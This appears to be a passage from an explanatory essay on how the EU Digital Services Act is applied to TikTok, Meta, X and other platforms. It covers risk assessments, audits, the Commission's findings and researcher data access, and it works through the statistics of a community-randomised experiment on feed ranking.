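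TikTok also reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out particular words or hashtags, but not whether they then saw less of what they wanted to avoid. To test dispersion, TikTok could have switched it off for a random group of users and counted how many people with and without it received, say, more than 20 videos on one sensitive theme among 100 in a row. Meta has already done a similar count internally for posts that Instagram's Explore page recommended to teenagers.

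Other assessments have the same weakness. Meta gave numerical scores to 122 risks in an early report, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*. The reliability of such scores depends on the measurements behind them, but Chapman and Steinberg found that the first two years of assessments contained no measures of whether the companies' remedies worked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that YouTube considered whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children, but did not show whether its time-limit tools reduced that risk.

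Chapman and Steinberg compared the European reports with documents from the American lawsuits, which contain much better data. TikTok's internal studies found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 and 25% of those aged 16 and 17 were active between midnight and 5 a.m. Its managers initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%, or 12 minutes for a teenager who spent four hours a day on the app. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on its optional break reminders. The companies therefore understood some of their safety tools well, including how little they would do, but left that knowledge out of their European assessments. Many of the documents are American, but the companies probably measured these things elsewhere too.

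The Commission has begun to penalise inadequate risk assessments. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that its assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining Temu's own service, including whether its recommender promoted illegal products. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, also quotes the Commission's preliminary view that Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 was "incomplete and arbitrary". Companies published new assessments in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. The outlet that published their article has built a library that lets AI assistants search the documents.

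### What the auditors checked

The first audits, published in late 2024, made little use of the auditors' wide powers. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and declined to give an opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended, but Holznagel (2025) argues in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that this is a reason to examine them. EY did check whether the ranking inputs YouTube describes publicly matched those in its code, but this can't show whether the ranking harms anyone.

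Holznagel notes that EY also did not mention a problem with the feed options that Article 38 requires. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling, so people had to choose it again. EY had agreed with Meta that it would not interpret the law, so it had no standard of its own for what counts as a real choice.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY said it had seen YouTube's recommendations change after it changed the settings, but did not report by how much. KPMG said it could not establish that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, because it did not have evidence about every change to the recommender. The paper notes that the auditor that admitted the limits of its evidence gave a negative conclusion, while vaguer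 claims led to positive ones. This could be a coincidence, since there were only four audits, but it gives auditors little reason to be frank about gaps in their evidence.

Several auditors also declined to judge subjects that the Commission was already investigating. The exception was X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, which found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender contributes to systemic risks. X rejected FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* A company can considerably influence what the public learns by replacing a critical auditor with a more cautious one.

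Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run sock-puppet audits, which test a platform using fake accounts, instead of relying on documents. In a study they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended by saying "You commented on similar videos", even though the accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only checked that TikTok provides explanations would have missed the error.

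Testing behaviour would be a clear improvement, but auditors would still have to decide what to test and how much harm is too much. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) argues that without common standards, the results depend on which firm does the audit. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, has said in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* that even with full access, it is "not yet clear exactly how an audit would work".

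### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission has gone further than the auditors. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night. In July the Commission told Meta to change the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram.

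On 6 November the European Commission turned to TikTok's feed algorithm. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how interacting with one kind of video brings more of the same, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. This pattern is well supported, and Kaplan and colleagues also saw it with their automated accounts. It is harder to prove that such exposure worsens anxiety or eating disorders. For its February findings, the Commission relied on TikTok's reports and internal data, published research and interviews with experts, and did not mention running its own experiment.

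The Commission may not need to prove that a feed caused harm to win a case. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require companies to assess risks carefully and take effective measures against them, so the Commission can fine a company for failing to investigate a plausible harm. Such a fine would not prove that the feed had made anyone ill.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it said the Commission had misrepresented how the platform works and that users have direct control over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). The findings remain preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

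The Commission has suggested that TikTok rely more on what users say they want and stop using viewing time to choose videos, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Dropping viewing time would change what people see, but its effect on them is hard to predict. If TikTok replaced viewing time with comments and shares, it could reward arguments, as Facebook did in 2018. The Commission also wants TikTok to test its algorithm regularly, which might catch such a problem if the tests measure more than how much people use the app.

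Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after allegations that TikTok had amplified one candidate and that outsiders had run influence operations. The Commission is investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop people manipulating its recommender, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. TikTok's records could show how many Romanians saw the candidate's videos and whether fake accounts had helped those videos spread, but not how many people changed their vote.

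### Which researchers have got data

X's resistance to sharing public data is the best documented. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for breaking transparency rules, partly because it had obstructed researchers. According to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) points out that the access X offered was equivalent to a service anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

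X rejected researchers who could not prove that they would use the data only to study systemic risks, a requirement the Commission considered too strict. The Commission also treated a wait of more than two months as an unlawful delay, and said that qualified researchers may collect public posts automatically without X's permission. These details come from a German article, *Digital Services Act*, on the news site netzpolitik.org.

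Researchers have also sued for access. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the research group Democracy Reporting International free access to public data until the end of June, with no limit on volume, so that it could study the Hungarian election. The group had lost an earlier case because it sued too late. The new ruling confirmed that researchers have a right to the data and can sue for it in their own country.

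In July the Commission accepted X's promises to provide free access, process applications faster and allow automated collection. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, is cautious about these promises because X had not given direct access to any researcher whose application appeared in a public tracker. Even if X keeps its promises, researchers can't tell from public posts who saw them.

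Private data could show that. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what researchers can request, including individual users' exposure and engagement histories, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. This route opened fully in October 2025. The Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. By about June, the Irish regulator had not yet ordered any platform to hand over data and had reportedly rejected one application, according to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson. So in the route's first eight months, no company based in Ireland was required to give a researcher private data through it.

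The companies' concerns about privacy, trade secrets and security are partly justified. A full record of what somebody watched could reveal their politics, health or sexuality, even without their name. Google has argued that data protection law makes it responsible for deciding which personal data an auditor needs. The 2025 rules let regulators require researchers to work inside a secure system without taking copies of the data. Under these rules, commercial interests can justify stricter conditions but don't automatically justify refusing access. This seems a sensible compromise, because a researcher can measure how often teenagers see dieting videos without learning their names or publishing TikTok's code.

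The Weizenbaum Institute reports that researchers have complained about inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* (Halil, Kollnig and Tamò-Larrieux, 2025) found that access took too long for urgent matters such as elections. Researchers also have to justify a request before they have seen the data. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the catalogues don't have to be complete.

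Data without proper documentation can be badly misleading. Chapman and Steinberg report, from experts hired by the plaintiffs, that about 13% of TikTok's American users under 18, or nearly 9 million, spent more than 3.5 hours a day on the app. That would mean TikTok had about 69 million American users under 18, nearly every child in the country, including babies. They also report that 10 million users, presumably meaning American minors, spent more than six hours a day on it. But TikTok described six hours as the level reached by its top 1% of users. If 10 million people are 1%, the total is a billion, so the 10 million probably includes users of all ages worldwide. The 2025 rules call for companies to supply documentation such as codebooks, which would help researchers avoid such mistakes.

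### What each kind of access can show

Different questions about feeds require different kinds of access.

| Access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | What people post and how much visible engagement it gets | Who saw a post, or what the feed chose not to show |
| Data donated by users | What real people watched over months or years | Whether other users are similar, or whether the feed changed them |
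| Sock-puppet accounts | How the feed responds to a particular behaviour | What real people usually see, or how it affects them |
| Exposure logs | What the feed offered each user, before and after a change | Whether they noticed it, or what would have happened otherwise |
| Past A/B test results | How a change affected anything the company measured | Effects nobody measured, or that reached both groups |
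| Code and trained model | How a post got its score, and which information affected it | Effects on users and society |
| Power to run experiments | What a chosen change does to people, and to communities if researchers randomise them | Very rare, very slow or worldwide effects |

European and British law lets people request a copy of their own data, which they can then donate to researchers without the company's approval. A team led by Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech collected TikTok archives from more than 10,000 British teenagers, according to The News International's *Research explores how TikTok's recommendation system may influence teen beliefs*. The archives can reveal late-night scrolling that leaves no public trace. Because TikTok plays videos one after another, a viewing history should also be close to a record of what the app showed the user, whereas a YouTube history leaves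 out every suggestion the viewer ignored. But teenagers who agree to share their histories may differ from those who refuse, perhaps because they have less to hide.

TikTok has objected that test accounts don't behave like real users. Researchers can answer that objection by using donated data to program the accounts to repeat what real teenagers did, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with YouTube histories. Researchers could then change one behaviour at a time and see how the feed responds.

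Exposure logs cover every user, but they don't necessarily record what each user saw. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, studied six months of records from a news app. Of the clicks that could be checked, only about 11% were on articles in the reader's recommendation list for that day, compared with 9% expected by chance. Many readers had found articles through headlines, notifications or other parts of the app. The records also showed what the system had recommended, but not whether it had appeared on the screen. Researchers therefore can't assume that readers saw every recommendation or that every click resulted from one.

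Past A/B tests could be the most useful data companies already have. They show cause and effect and involve far more people than academics can recruit, and researchers can use them to examine outcomes the company ignored. The test of TikTok's 60-minute limit, for example, could have shown European regulators how little the limit reduced use. Researchers would need a list of all the tests on a subject, since a company could otherwise supply only the flattering ones. Companies would also have to keep old versions of their rankers so that researchers could rerun them.

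### An experiment on whole communities

None of this would measure how a ranking affects a society in which nearly everybody has it. To measure that, researchers would have to randomise whole communities instead of individuals. Suppose the Commission required TikTok to stop using viewing time to rank videos. TikTok could divide a million users into 100 communities of 10,000, make the change for everyone in 50 randomly chosen communities, and keep the old ranking in the other 50 for a year. Researchers would then compare sleep, mood, political hostility and what people post in the two groups.

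This design needs many more people than an ordinary test, because people in the same place tend to be alike. If a factory closes, thousands of neighbours may become unhappier for reasons unrelated to TikTok. Statisticians describe this resemblance with a number, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between communities. Even a small value matters when each community has many users, m. With 10,000 users per community and a ρ of 0.01:

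design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 101

effective number of users = 1,000,000 ÷ 101 ≈ 9,900

The million users therefore provide about as much information as 9,900 unrelated people. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, an experiment on them would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.056 standard deviations. It would very probably detect a shift as large as the one in political opinions on X (0.12), but would often miss the reduction in hostility from the best rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge (about 0.04).

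Adding users to the same communities would hardly help, because ten million users in 100 communities would count as about 9,990 people. Adding a million users in another 100 communities would double the effective number to about 19,800 and let researchers detect a change of 0.04. Researchers also don't have to survey everyone who has the new feed. Answers from 500 people in each of the original 100 communities, 50,000 in all, would count as about 8,350, nearly as many as answers from the whole million.

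A harder problem is spillover between communities, because people on TikTok watch videos from everywhere. In the earlier wellbeing example, a person gained 2 points from having a new feed and lost 5 from living among others who had it. Let s be the share of that second effect that comes from a person's own community:

measured effect = 2 − 5s

If s is 0.6, the experiment shows a loss of 1 point. This understates the true loss of 3 points, but it is much closer than the gain of 2 points that an ordinary test would show. If s is 0.3, the experiment wrongly shows a gain of half a point. Researchers could reduce spillover inside the app by grouping people who mostly watch the same creators. But those people may live far apart, so the experiment would miss more of the spillover between neighbours and classmates.

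A third set of communities, where TikTok would change the feed for a random half of users, could help measure spillover. If s is 0.6, people there who kept the old feed would end up 1.5 points worse off than people in unchanged communities (0.6 × 0.5 × 5). Such a difference would be direct evidence that a feed affects people who don't use it.

An experiment that randomised towns would still miss how national politicians and large publishers respond, because they would not change their posts for only 50 towns. Randomising entire countries would include their responses, but the EU has only 27 member states. Evidence about national politics will therefore probably remain weaker than evidence about schools, local news and teenagers' sleep.

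The experiment would also have to last long enough for people to adapt, and a year would be a reasonable minimum. European parties told Facebook about their more negative campaigning 15 months after its 2018 ranking change. TikTok would have to make any other changes to its feed in all the communities at the same time. Before starting, the company should record what it expects to happen, to test how well it understands its own feed.

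Consent is difficult because the experiment could affect people who never open the app. Whether researchers should change people's feeds without asking is an open question, even though companies already do so for millions of people. TikTok could announce the experiment publicly and let users opt out, and an independent ethics committee could stop it if serious harm appeared. Researchers would ask for consent before surveying anyone, and would need parents' permission for younger teenagers. They would also have to count people who opted out as part of their community, because excluding them from the analysis could make the two sets of communities differ from the start. If a fifth opted out, the measured effect would shrink by about a fifth.

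Keeping the old feed in half the communities also raises an ethical objection if the new one is safer. Delay is easier to defend when experts don't know whether a change will help, as with removing viewing time. If the benefits became clear early, TikTok could introduce the change everywhere at once.

Article 40 gives researchers access to data, but no power to make a company run such an experiment. The Commission could still ask for one when it negotiates with a company over a suspected breach, since it has already accepted binding commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress. The law may also change. On 4 December 2026 the Commission began collecting evidence on how well the DSA works, and it aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). Researchers can respond until 22 January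 and ask for the power to run experiments.
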